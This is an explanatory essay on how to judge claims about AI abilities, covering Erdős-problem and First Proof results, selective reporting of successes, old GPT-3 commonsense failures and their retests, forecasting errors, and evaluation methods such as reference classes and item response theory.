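Nobody had solved these 68 problems, and even an excellent mathematician would probably fail nearly all of them, so a failure barely lowers the estimate of a model's ability. A success raises it a lot, because a system with no mathematical ability has practically no chance of producing a valid Lean proof by luck. On an ordinary exam, 2 out of 68 would be a terrible result, since random guessing on four-option questions would average 17. Examiners also set questions that a well-prepared student can answer, so a very low score is evidence that the student lacks something other students have.

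A similar percentage can mean much less on another list. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on 353 Erdős statements and resolved nine, or 2.5%. The 353 were all the statements that volunteers happened to have written in Lean, including variants and parts of larger problems. The nine results clearly settled only four problems.

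The rate is far higher for research conjectures in general. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave OpenAI models up to three passes at each, at a median cost of less than $2 per pass. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A fresh copy of the model checked these and accepted 84%. If its verdicts are right, the models resolved just over half of the conjectures.

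No expert checked the answers, however, and some were technically right but probably useless. One counterexample was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was presumably meant to exclude. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes were standard examples that a specialist would try early. A success rate of around 50% on such conjectures is therefore compatible with a rate of 3% on Bloom's list.

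His list leaves out problems that people had solved and those that AI had solved by August. Leaving them out lowers the score, as it does in exams built from questions that models fail. Adding back Bloom's three to five earlier AI solutions would give 5 out of 71 to 7 out of 73, or 7% to 10%, though different systems produced those solutions with unknown budgets.

Neither list represents all of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests whether a model can solve problems, while in much research the harder part is finding the right question. A model could score 100% and still be unable to find the right question.

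### Problems that people had just solved

The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, uses research problems whose solutions people have found but not published, so models can't look up the answers and the problems are known to be solvable. *First Proof* (2026) introduced an informal first round in February. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test of four systems on ten problems. The organisers ran the systems themselves, and two or three experts graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

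Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system solved six or seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own solved four or five, depending on how you count borderline cases. Nature wrote that the systems "didn't live up to" the skills of top mathematicians.

But no mathematician took the test. Each contributor had solved one problem in their own field, often over weeks or months, while each system had 24 hours to solve ten problems in ten fields. As with ARC-AGI-3, the 100% for people came from the whole group and from how the organisers chose the problems. A single mathematician given the same ten problems and 24 hours would probably have solved very few.

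The time people needed for a problem was also a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time over two weeks on his problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. Another problem took three mathematicians four to five weeks, yet one system solved it with a new method that impressed the referees.

Three systems passed a geometry problem by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a related result. Two of them copied even his labels without citing the paper. A journal would probably have rejected a person's paper for this, but the organisers had told referees not to fail correct mathematics because of bad citations. Although the solutions were poor scholarship, they were good evidence that the systems could adapt a difficult proof.

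### A baseline for people

The human score on Bloom's list was 0 out of 68 in August 2026, because he had picked only unsolved problems. A more useful baseline would be the number of problems mathematicians solve per month of work.

Researchers could pay mathematicians to spend a month each on the same list without AI, working on whichever problems they choose. But solutions may be very rare. If experts solved an average of one problem per 200 months of work, a study of 100 mathematicians would still have a 61% chance of finding no solutions.

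An easier way would be to reconstruct the list as it stood in, say, 2015. Someone would pick the most important open problems using only what mathematicians knew then, and count how many of them people solved over the next five years. The expert-months spent on them would be a rough estimate, since mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts either.

Even without such a study, we can roughly compare costs. If we assume an expert-month costs $10,000, Astra's official run cost about one expert-month per solution, and all the attempts together cost four to five expert-months per solution. To match even the higher figure, a mathematician would have to solve one of these problems every four or five months. Attempts on most of the list have failed for decades, which suggests that mathematicians don't solve them that quickly.

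### The ten solutions of October 2025

The phrase "previously unsolved" had already misled people a year earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, followed with a post that has since disappeared: "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that all had been open for decades.

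Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a paper with a solution (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, 2025). GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he didn't know about.

Sellke accurately described the problems as "listed as open", but Weil called them "previously unsolved", which was false. "Found solutions" could mean that GPT-5 had located existing solutions or worked out new ones. Olson (2025) was the harshest, writing in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped the answers off the internet and regurgitated them.

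The output showed that GPT-5 could find relevant papers that the person maintaining the list had missed, which is a useful skill for a research assistant. It was no evidence that the model could prove any of the ten results. To judge how good GPT-5 was at finding papers, a reader would also need to know how many problems it had searched for and how often it had suggested a paper that didn't contain a solution.

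The same mistake is less likely with Astra's results, because mathematicians have worked on most of the 68 problems for decades and would probably know of a published solution. On Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression, Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture also contain three distinct arguments, as do its four proofs of another. A model repeating one published proof would probably have given the same argument each time.

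### The missing failures

The mathematician Terence Tao complains that companies announce successes but not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call this "a numerator without a denominator". In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template, with blanks for the cost, human supervision, kind of task, success rate and quality. Announcements often leave several of these blanks unfilled.

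In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten long-standing problems. Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack* reports that the company estimated the cost at about $2,000, or $200 per problem. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems, and that the company hadn't disclosed how many attempts had failed or what they had cost.

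According to Epoch AI's figures, Astra's cheapest solutions to its five problems cost $1,586 in total, or $317 each. With the failed and repeated attempts included, each solved problem cost more than $44,000, about 140 times as much. Someone who saw only the five successful attempts would greatly underestimate the cost of solving an important open problem.

OpenAI disclosed more about its October release. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that an unreleased model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The success rate is about 9% counting families and 18% counting manuscripts. Neither rate is comparable to Astra's 2.9% because the problems and budgets differed.

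| Claim | Problems attempted | Reported successes | Who chose the problems | Who or what checked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, October 2025 | Not stated | 10 | Not stated | Bloom, after the announcement |
| First Proof, second batch | 10 | 7, by at least one of four systems | Independent mathematicians | Expert referees |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not disclosed | 10 | OpenAI | Lean |
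| FrontierMath Erdős, official run | 68 | 2 | Bloom, in advance | Lean |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 families | OpenAI | Lean for many, experts for some |

When a company chooses which successes to report, readers can learn that its system solved those problems, but not how likely it is to solve the next one. Estimating that likelihood requires a list of problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted. The company's chosen successes may still include more important mathematics than those from a fixed list.

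The last column matters because Lean checks only what someone has written in Lean. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The explanation that comes with a proof can also differ from the code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. In FrontierMath Erdős, software wrote 18 of the 68 Lean statements, and Bloom compared each of these with the original problem.

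## What past failures predicted about later models

Within two months of GPT-6 Astra's attempts on Bloom's list, someone had solved at least 12 of the Erdős problems it had missed. A result about one AI system can go out of date this quickly, but people often cite old results as evidence of what the next system will or won't do. The best-documented cases involve GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) describes emails in which Pinker, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

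### A glass of juice

Marcus and Davis published their examples in August 2020 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an MIT Technology Review article. In one prompt, "you" absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had no idea that grape juice is a drink. In their view, it had merely produced words that often follow phrases like "you can't smell anything". A defender can accept that explanation but argue that GPT-3 was continuing a story, not answering a question, and that stories usually end badly when they dwell on an ingredient the hero can't smell. On this reading, the output is weak evidence of what the model knew about juice.

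*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests. With randomness turned off, GPT-3 also wrote that people who drank bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant ended up in hospital. Marcus and Davis marked these three answers as successes, but the ending was much the same whatever the liquid. The same storytelling tendency could explain all four answers, so the successes are poor evidence that GPT-3 knew bleach was dangerous.

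The article also reports that GPT-3 correctly chose "safe" when the prompt told it to judge whether mixtures were dangerous and offered two options. Marcus and Davis objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work, which is a good reason not to rely on the model. The success is also weak evidence of knowledge, because a guess would be right half the time. Replacing the liquid with bleach in the same prompt would have shown whether the answer depended on the liquid.

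Their choice of examples made GPT-3 look worse. They first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, then dropped the ones it answered sensibly and did not record how many there were. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in the remaining tests, and warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless".

They also ran most prompts at two randomness settings, and for at least two prompts the article printed only the worse answer. In one of these prompts, a table is too wide for a doorway. At one setting GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half, and at the other it proposed taking the table apart, which they marked as a success.

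### The same prompts in 2022

In 2022 Alexander tested an improved version of GPT-3 on six prompts that the original had failed. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran almost the whole set.

| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
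| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

They pointed out that Alexander's test could detect only improvement, because he had picked prompts that the old model failed. In one item, six frogs are on a log, two leave, and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Even an unchanged model would get some of its old failures right on a second try, as the two answers about the table show. Alexander's selection therefore made the new model look better, much as the AI Dungeon screening had made the old one look worse.

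The overall gain of five percentage points could easily be chance with so few tests, but the kind of mistake also changed, which the totals don't show. Davis and Marcus found that the new version was much less likely to give bizarre answers or go off topic. It now had the drinker spit out the bleach, and it said the grape juice would "probably be fine". They marked the grape juice answer as flawed because it also said the drink wouldn't taste great. Such strict marking could make real progress look small, though it also caught genuine mistakes, such as the one about the frogs.

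An older set of failures had disappeared faster. The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* describes giving GPT-3 questions that Marcus had used to criticise GPT-2. The prompt presented the model as Stephen Hawking, who answers correctly even when the questions are silly, and GPT-3 answered all of them well. Since both the model and the prompt had changed, the test can't show which made the difference.

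### What do fried eggs eat for breakfast?

In June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a different kind of failure in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and David Bender had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, and it answered them seriously. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, for example, it said toast and fruit. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

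The LessWrong user rictic replied to Hofstadter in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022). The new prompt told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense, and rictic flipped a coin to decide whether to ask a sensible question or a nonsensical one. In a single attempt at the default settings, GPT-3 reliably told the two apart. It had apparently answered Hofstadter's questions as if they made sense, even though it could recognize nonsense.

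One commenter objected that the new prompt made the test much easier by announcing that some questions would be nonsense. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a question has a one in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. To become 80% sure that it is, the reader needs a clue about 40,000 times as common in nonsense questions as in sensible ones. If the announcement raises that starting chance to one in three, a clue eight times as common is enough. A crude clue could be that strong, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same question. The reply therefore refutes the claim that GPT-3 couldn't separate these questions at all, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 understood them well.

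Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He gave it three options (answer, "I don't know" or "yo be real"), with examples of each. It did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable". It answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. The sample was small, but Davis reported every question he asked with that prompt.

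By the end of the year, according to commenters on rictic's post, ChatGPT could handle Hofstadter's examples without a special instruction. One added that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing still often made things up. Hofstadter's questions no longer caused failures within months, but the more general fault he was describing, giving confident answers with no basis, was still common.

### What a successful prompt proves

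The writer Gwern (2020) gave the best-known argument against inferring inability from failures like these: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means collecting a model's outputs. Gwern found that when GPT-3 failed, changing the prompt or settings nearly always worked eventually.

The randomness setting alone can change the result. According to a comment on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, GPT-3 with randomness turned off repeats the same wrong answer every time, even if it would nearly always find the right one by generating several answers and ranking them. Rerunning the prompt ten times at that setting gives no more information than running it once.

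The argument is weaker than it sounds on both sides. A success shows knowledge only if the model was unlikely to succeed without that knowledge. A model that guesses on a two-option question has a 97% chance of being right at least once across five wordings. A prompt can also supply part of the answer, as rictic's did by including a warning about nonsense.

Failed prompts can't prove that a model lacks knowledge, but repeated failures can make it likely. Suppose any reasonable prompt has a 30% chance of getting the right answer from a model that knows it. If the prompts are independent, ten of them will all fail only about 3% of the time. Gwern's reports of eventual success are useful evidence that many early failures came from the prompt, but they don't include the number of prompts each success took. They also don't resolve Marcus and Davis's practical complaint, because a user who doesn't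 already know the answer can't tell which prompt worked.

### A three-year bet on pictures

In June 2022, Alexander also bet money with a commenter called Vitor that image generators would be able to draw complicated scenes by June 2025. Generators at the time could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but had trouble putting the lipstick on the fox. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the terms.

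- There were five prompts, including "Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball".
- The generator got ten tries at each.
- Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.
- The loser would pay $100, and Gwern would judge any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander got good results from Google's Imagen and announced that he had won. Commenters complained that the pictures still weren't quite right. Edwin Chen, of the data-labelling company Surge, tested the generators and concluded that they weren't good enough yet. Alexander withdrew the claim and apologised to Vitor, according to *Edwin Chen*, a wiki page that quotes his posts.

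In January 2024, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also failed to meet the bet's terms. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a forum post from around the end of that year, found a newer Google model's results fairly convincing. Its writer worried, however, that Chen was a very strict grader. ChatGPT 4o later met the terms, and Alexander (2025) announced his second victory that July.

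His original forecast was right, but he misjudged how close the generators were in 2022. Their nearly correct pictures made the problem look almost solved, but getting the last details right took over two more years.

The bet's terms were also fairly generous. A generator that gets only one picture in ten completely right has a 65% chance of producing a good one in ten tries, and a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts, which was enough to win. The result shows that a generator could draw such scenes, but an illustrator who needs the first picture to be right would need the pass@1 score. The generators still failed on very complex prompts when Alexander claimed his win.

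### Old failures in new papers

Papers can also cite an old failure as if it were current. Bowman (2021) gives an example from language research in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. In 2017 Jia and Liang altered the passages in SQuAD, a reading test, in ways that lowered the scores of the models of the time but did not confuse people. Later papers cited the result as a fact about current systems. The best 2017 model they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on one set with altered passages. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69. XLNet still scored 20 points lower on the altered passages, but that drop was less than half the earlier one.

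Bowman then took a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models, all from the 2021 conference NAACL. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. GPT-3 had been out for a year by the time of the conference. Ten papers are too few to establish the exact share that studied newer models. If the share were a quarter, a sample of ten would still miss them about 6% of the time. But the sample is good evidence that old models were the norm.

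Such delays are often reasonable, because careful analysis takes time and researchers want to work on a model whose behaviour others have already documented. But a reader who knows the weaknesses of a model from three years earlier may wrongly decide that the latest model's successes can't be real. On one test that required common sense to work out what a pronoun referred to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, scored 96%. Researchers could have run most of their BERT tests on DeBERTa with little extra work.

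Bowman also describes how a philosophical claim can turn into a prediction about performance. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, in the sense of a link between words and the world outside language. Other papers cited this as if it showed that models would do badly at language tasks, which the argument doesn't imply. A program could translate perfectly without having learned meaning in this sense.

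Understating what models can do also does practical harm. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is biased. Bowman accepts that hype is a problem too, probably a worse one in company announcements and the press.

### From 3% to 95%

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 shows how quickly a failure can now go out of date. The best score was 3% in May 2025 and 95% in a table OpenAI published in September 2026. The 95% is the company's own figure, but Claude Opus 5 had already reached 90.4% that summer.

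In May 2025 the 3% score was an accurate measurement of performance, and the claim that models couldn't solve these puzzles was nearly right. But the score couldn't be used to predict how long that would last, because two models can both score 3% when one needs only a small improvement to solve most of the puzzles and the other has no useful method. Familiarity with the format may also explain part of the later rise in scores.

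AI experts and skilled forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. The experts had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters had put it at 2.3%. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

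People who bet money on slow progress made a similar mistake. On the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the bettors wrote that they would very probably lose. He said his timelines had been too long, and he hadn't noticed that existing trends already pointed to a loss unless progress slowed a lot.

Even AI Futures, a forecasting group known for expecting fast progress, said in 2026 that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Its two lead forecasters shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

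### Forecasts that expected too much

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do the work better within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

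His narrower claim may still prove right, but it can't support his advice. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, perform procedures and discuss results with other doctors. Reading a set of test scans better than a radiologist doesn't show that a program can do those tasks. A program that reads scans faster may also lead doctors to order more of them. His advice and the mistake that Bowman criticises both stretch a result far beyond the task that produced it.

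In March 2025, when programming test scores were rising quickly, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That September, Mowshowitz (2025) called the prediction definitively false in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*. He estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production.

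Models did improve in those six months, but not enough to meet the forecast. Mowshowitz said this was because the models of early 2025 weren't ready, and companies don't adopt new tools that fast anyway. His two estimates differ because AI can write a lot of code that nobody ends up using, so counting generated code makes AI look about twice as useful as counting production code does. Both are one commentator's rough figures, but the true share would have to be more than double the higher one for the forecast to have been right.

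In these cases, forecasters tended to underestimate test scores and overestimate how much jobs and workplaces would change. This pattern is plausible because a model can improve in one training run, while an organisation has to change how its people work. But a handful of famous forecasts is too few to establish it as a rule.

### Which failures went away

The failures that disappeared fastest came from how the test was set up. GPT-3 could roughly separate Hofstadter's nonsense questions from sensible ones once someone told it that a question could be nonsense. The model hadn't changed, so the original failure was weak evidence of what GPT-3 could do even at the time.

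Other failures disappeared when developers built larger or better-trained models. These include the pronoun questions BERT got wrong, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the fox and basketball examples. Developers usually change model size, training data and training method together, so it is rarely clear which made the difference. A missing tool may explain some failures, such as GPT-4's trouble with shuffled alphabets before it could run code.

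Some faults have lasted through several generations of models. In December 2024 Marcus and Davis were still writing about image generators' "persistent trouble with compositionality and parts", a title listed in Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments*. Models still made up answers after Hofstadter's questions stopped exposing the problem. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases, and in late 2026 METR still found models weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. These faults are broad, so a single good answer can't refute a claim about them. "Models make things up" stays true as long as they sometimes do, which makes it harder to disprove than "GPT-3 thinks grape juice is poisonous".

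All of this evidence comes from cases that somebody had a reason to remember. An optimist collects failures that later models overcame, and a sceptic collects new failures that resemble old ones. If 60 of 100 claims about AI's limits were out of date and 40 were still true, each of them could publish ten examples that all supported their view. Even careful critics leave out some correct answers. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) described his examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentioned about ten correct answers that he hadn't included.

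Marcus and Davis's 157 tests come closest to a fixed list, because the two researchers published the successes with the failures and later reran nearly all of the prompts. But they had screened out the easy prompts, and they discouraged other researchers from using the set to measure progress. A better list would start with a random sample of dated claims, some that models can't do something and others that they soon will. Researchers would then test each claim on later models, by the standard its author had used. Even if 20 randomly drawn failures had all disappeared, as many as 14% of all such failures could still remain.

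## How to choose the reference class, difficulty and baseline

Evaluators can avoid many disputes like the one over Marcus and Davis's screened prompts by making and recording their main choices before they see any results.

In this invented example, a company gets 20,000 supplier invoices a year, and its clerks check each one against the purchase order before anyone pays it. The company is trying out an AI assistant that does the same check and approves or queries each invoice. During the trial, an employee posts a picture of an invoice that the assistant approved. It lists 12 chairs at £45 each but gives the total as £5,400 instead of £540. Thousands of people share the picture as proof that the assistant can't multiply.

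The company plans a proper test and makes these decisions in order.

| Decision | Choice in the invoice test | Earlier dispute about the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant can do this check at least as well as the clerks | The "previously unsolved" Erdős problems |
| Reference class | 200 invoices drawn at random from the past year | Bloom's 68 problems |
| Difficulty scale | Note each invoice's length and whether it is a digital file or a photograph | Tower of Hanoi |
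| Baseline | Three clerks check the same 200 invoices | The 100% for people on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Elicitation | The software and instructions the company would really use, adjusted only on other invoices | Astra's two harnesses |
| Grader | Two accountants agree on the right decision for each invoice before seeing any answers | SWE-bench's tests |
| Number of attempts | One per invoice | Humanity's First Exam |
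| Result that would change the conclusion | Written down in advance, separately for files and photographs | The bet on image generators |

The claim comes first because the other choices depend on it. If the claim were about all businesses, one company's invoices would be the wrong sample. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report evaluations, also puts the plan, the definition of a correct answer, a pilot run and checks for contamination before the evaluation. A pilot on a few spare invoices might reveal that the clerks query missing order numbers while the assistant has instructions to ignore them.

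### What the test is supposed to measure

Construct validity is how well a score reflects what the test claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) assessed it in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with help from 29 expert reviewers.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test was valid | 53.4% |
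| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score wouldn't predict how a model handles awkward numbers. The company would make the same mistake if it tested the assistant on the tidy sample invoices that came with the software.

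They also recommend measuring incidental skills separately. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a specific format, and following the format can itself be hard for a model. If the assistant has to reply with the code "Q" and writes "query" instead, the company should record a formatting error and let the assistant try again, because the claim is about checking invoices.

Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the review's papers and agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which include many of the best known. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper never argues that it is, so the 53.4% measures only how often researchers argue that their benchmarks are valid.

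### One error, many reference classes

The chair invoice belongs to many classes, including the company's invoices, photographed invoices, invoices with a wrong total, and sums that a ten-year-old could do. The assistant's error rate may differ in each, and nothing in the picture determines which rate is relevant.

Philosophers had usually treated the reference class problem as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects rival theories that are informative enough to guide reasoning. He solves part of the problem by treating every probability as relative to a condition. The assistant has one chance of error given that an invoice is a photograph and another given that it is for furniture, but no "true" chance independent of any condition. He accepts that this doesn't tell a person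 who has to act which condition to use.

Suppose the company's test produces these errors.

| Invoices | Assistant | Clerks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 faulty digital files | 0 approved | 3 approved |
| 145 correct digital files | 1 queried | 4 queried |
| 5 faulty photographs | 2 approved | 1 approved |
| 35 correct photographs | 3 queried | 1 queried |
| All 200 | 6 errors (3%) | 9 errors (4.5%) |

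The assistant's error rate is 3% on all invoices, 0.6% on digital files and 12.5% on photographs. All three figures are correct, but the last two are more useful to the company because it can tell photographs from digital files before anyone checks them, and could send the photographs to the clerks.

A class can be too narrow to provide enough data. The sample may contain no photographed invoices with a total ten times too high, and a detailed enough description of the chair invoice would fit no other invoice. A common rule, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Even 40 photographs give only a rough estimate. If five of them have errors, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 26%.

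The company should also choose its classes before it sees the errors. If the 200 invoices came from 50 suppliers with four invoices each, at least one supplier would have an error rate of 25% or more, wherever the six errors fell.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that when someone makes many predictions at once, statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem, although they can't solve it for an individual case. With 20,000 invoices a year, the company can check whether its predicted error rates are accurate in many overlapping classes, but it still won't have a single correct probability for the chair invoice.

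### Putting difficulty on a scale

An average score treats every item alike. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each test taker. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the test taker's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, the chance of success is 50%.
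- a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. An item with a near zero is about as hard for strong test takers as for weak ones.
- exp is the exponential function, so exp(−1.5) means e, about 2.718, to the power of −1.5.

Suppose the assistant has an ability (θ) of 2, and an invoice has a difficulty (b) of 1 and a discrimination (a) of 1.5. Then a(θ − b) is 1.5 × (2 − 1), or 1.5, and the chance of a correct decision is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%. With the same discrimination, the chance is 99% on an easy invoice with a difficulty of −1 and 18% on a hard one with a difficulty of 3.

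METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of a task's length in place of b. Item response theory usually has no such outside measure of difficulty, so the evaluator estimates a and b from the answers of many test takers, choosing the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

Average accuracy and ability estimates can give different results. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, tested seven small open models on eight kinds of question. The two methods generally ranked the models in the same order, but one Qwen model with the same accuracy on two question sets received a higher ability estimate on the set with harder questions.

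### When a system misses an easy item

Multiplying 12 by 45 is easy, and the assistant has caught much subtler problems, such as a delivery charge that a supplier had split across three invoices. On the curve above, it would get an invoice with a difficulty of −1 wrong only 1.1% of the time. But if half of the company's 20,000 invoices were that easy, it would make about 110 errors on them a year. People would share the silliest one, so a single odd failure in a long record is not surprising.

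If an evaluator wants to know why it happened, there are three main possibilities.

**The item is bad.** Perhaps the company ordered 120 chairs and the last digit faded in the photograph. Then £5,400 is the right total, and the assistant was right to approve it. The picture people shared doesn't include the purchase order, so they couldn't have known. Items that strong test takers miss as often as weak ones also deserve a second look, as did the MMLU questions where every model disagreed with the answer key.

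**The system had a lapse.** Jo and Wilson describe cognitive diagnostic models, which allow for this. These models specify the skills each item requires. A test taker with all of them still answers wrongly with a small "slip" probability, and one who lacks a skill still answers correctly with some "guess" probability. If the assistant's slip probability is 2%, it should get the chair invoice right on nearly every rerun.

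**The item needs a second ability.** The curve has only one θ, so it can't represent a system that is good at arithmetic and bad at reading photographs, but a cognitive diagnostic model can. In one version of the model, a test taker needs every skill listed for an item to pass it. In another, any one of the skills is enough, which suits items that people can solve in several ways.

The company can easily check all three. Suppose the purchase order does say 12 chairs, so the item is sound. In ten reruns, the assistant approves the photograph nine times, far more often than a 2% error rate would explain. When someone types the same figures into a digital invoice, the assistant queries it every time. The people who shared the picture had therefore found a real fault but misidentified it, because the assistant can multiply but can't reliably read this kind of photograph.

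### Rating tasks by what they demand

An item's difficulty doesn't show what makes it hard, so several researchers have begun to rate items by the abilities each one requires. They use a framework called ADeLe, in which a language model follows written rubrics to rate each item from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as quantitative reasoning or attention.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, explain the idea with a high jumper. Knowing that she has cleared 85% of her jumps doesn't help us predict her next one unless we know how high the bars were. If we know that she clears two metres and fails above that, we can predict the result from the height of the bar. They argue that a system with predictable failures can be more useful at work than a more accurate one whose failures follow no pattern. The invoice assistant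 is a good example, because once the company knows that it fails on photographs, it can route them elsewhere.

Researchers used demand ratings to profile six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which abilities mattered in their work. The profiles varied more between abilities than between model families, so choosing the right task may matter more than choosing the right company. The employees' answers were fairly similar across fields.

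Evidence that such profiles predict anything is still limited. Prunty and colleagues checked their method on simulated agents whose abilities they had set themselves, and it recovered those abilities. This tests the statistics but doesn't establish that a profile predicts success in an office. They also warn that the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it a task required. Suppose a simplified version of such a score weights arithmetic at 50%, comparing documents at 30% and reading images at 20%, and the assistant is at levels 5, 4 and 1. The weighted average is 3.9 out of 5, a high score even though the assistant can't handle photographs. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot, but say the scores can't replace the pilot.

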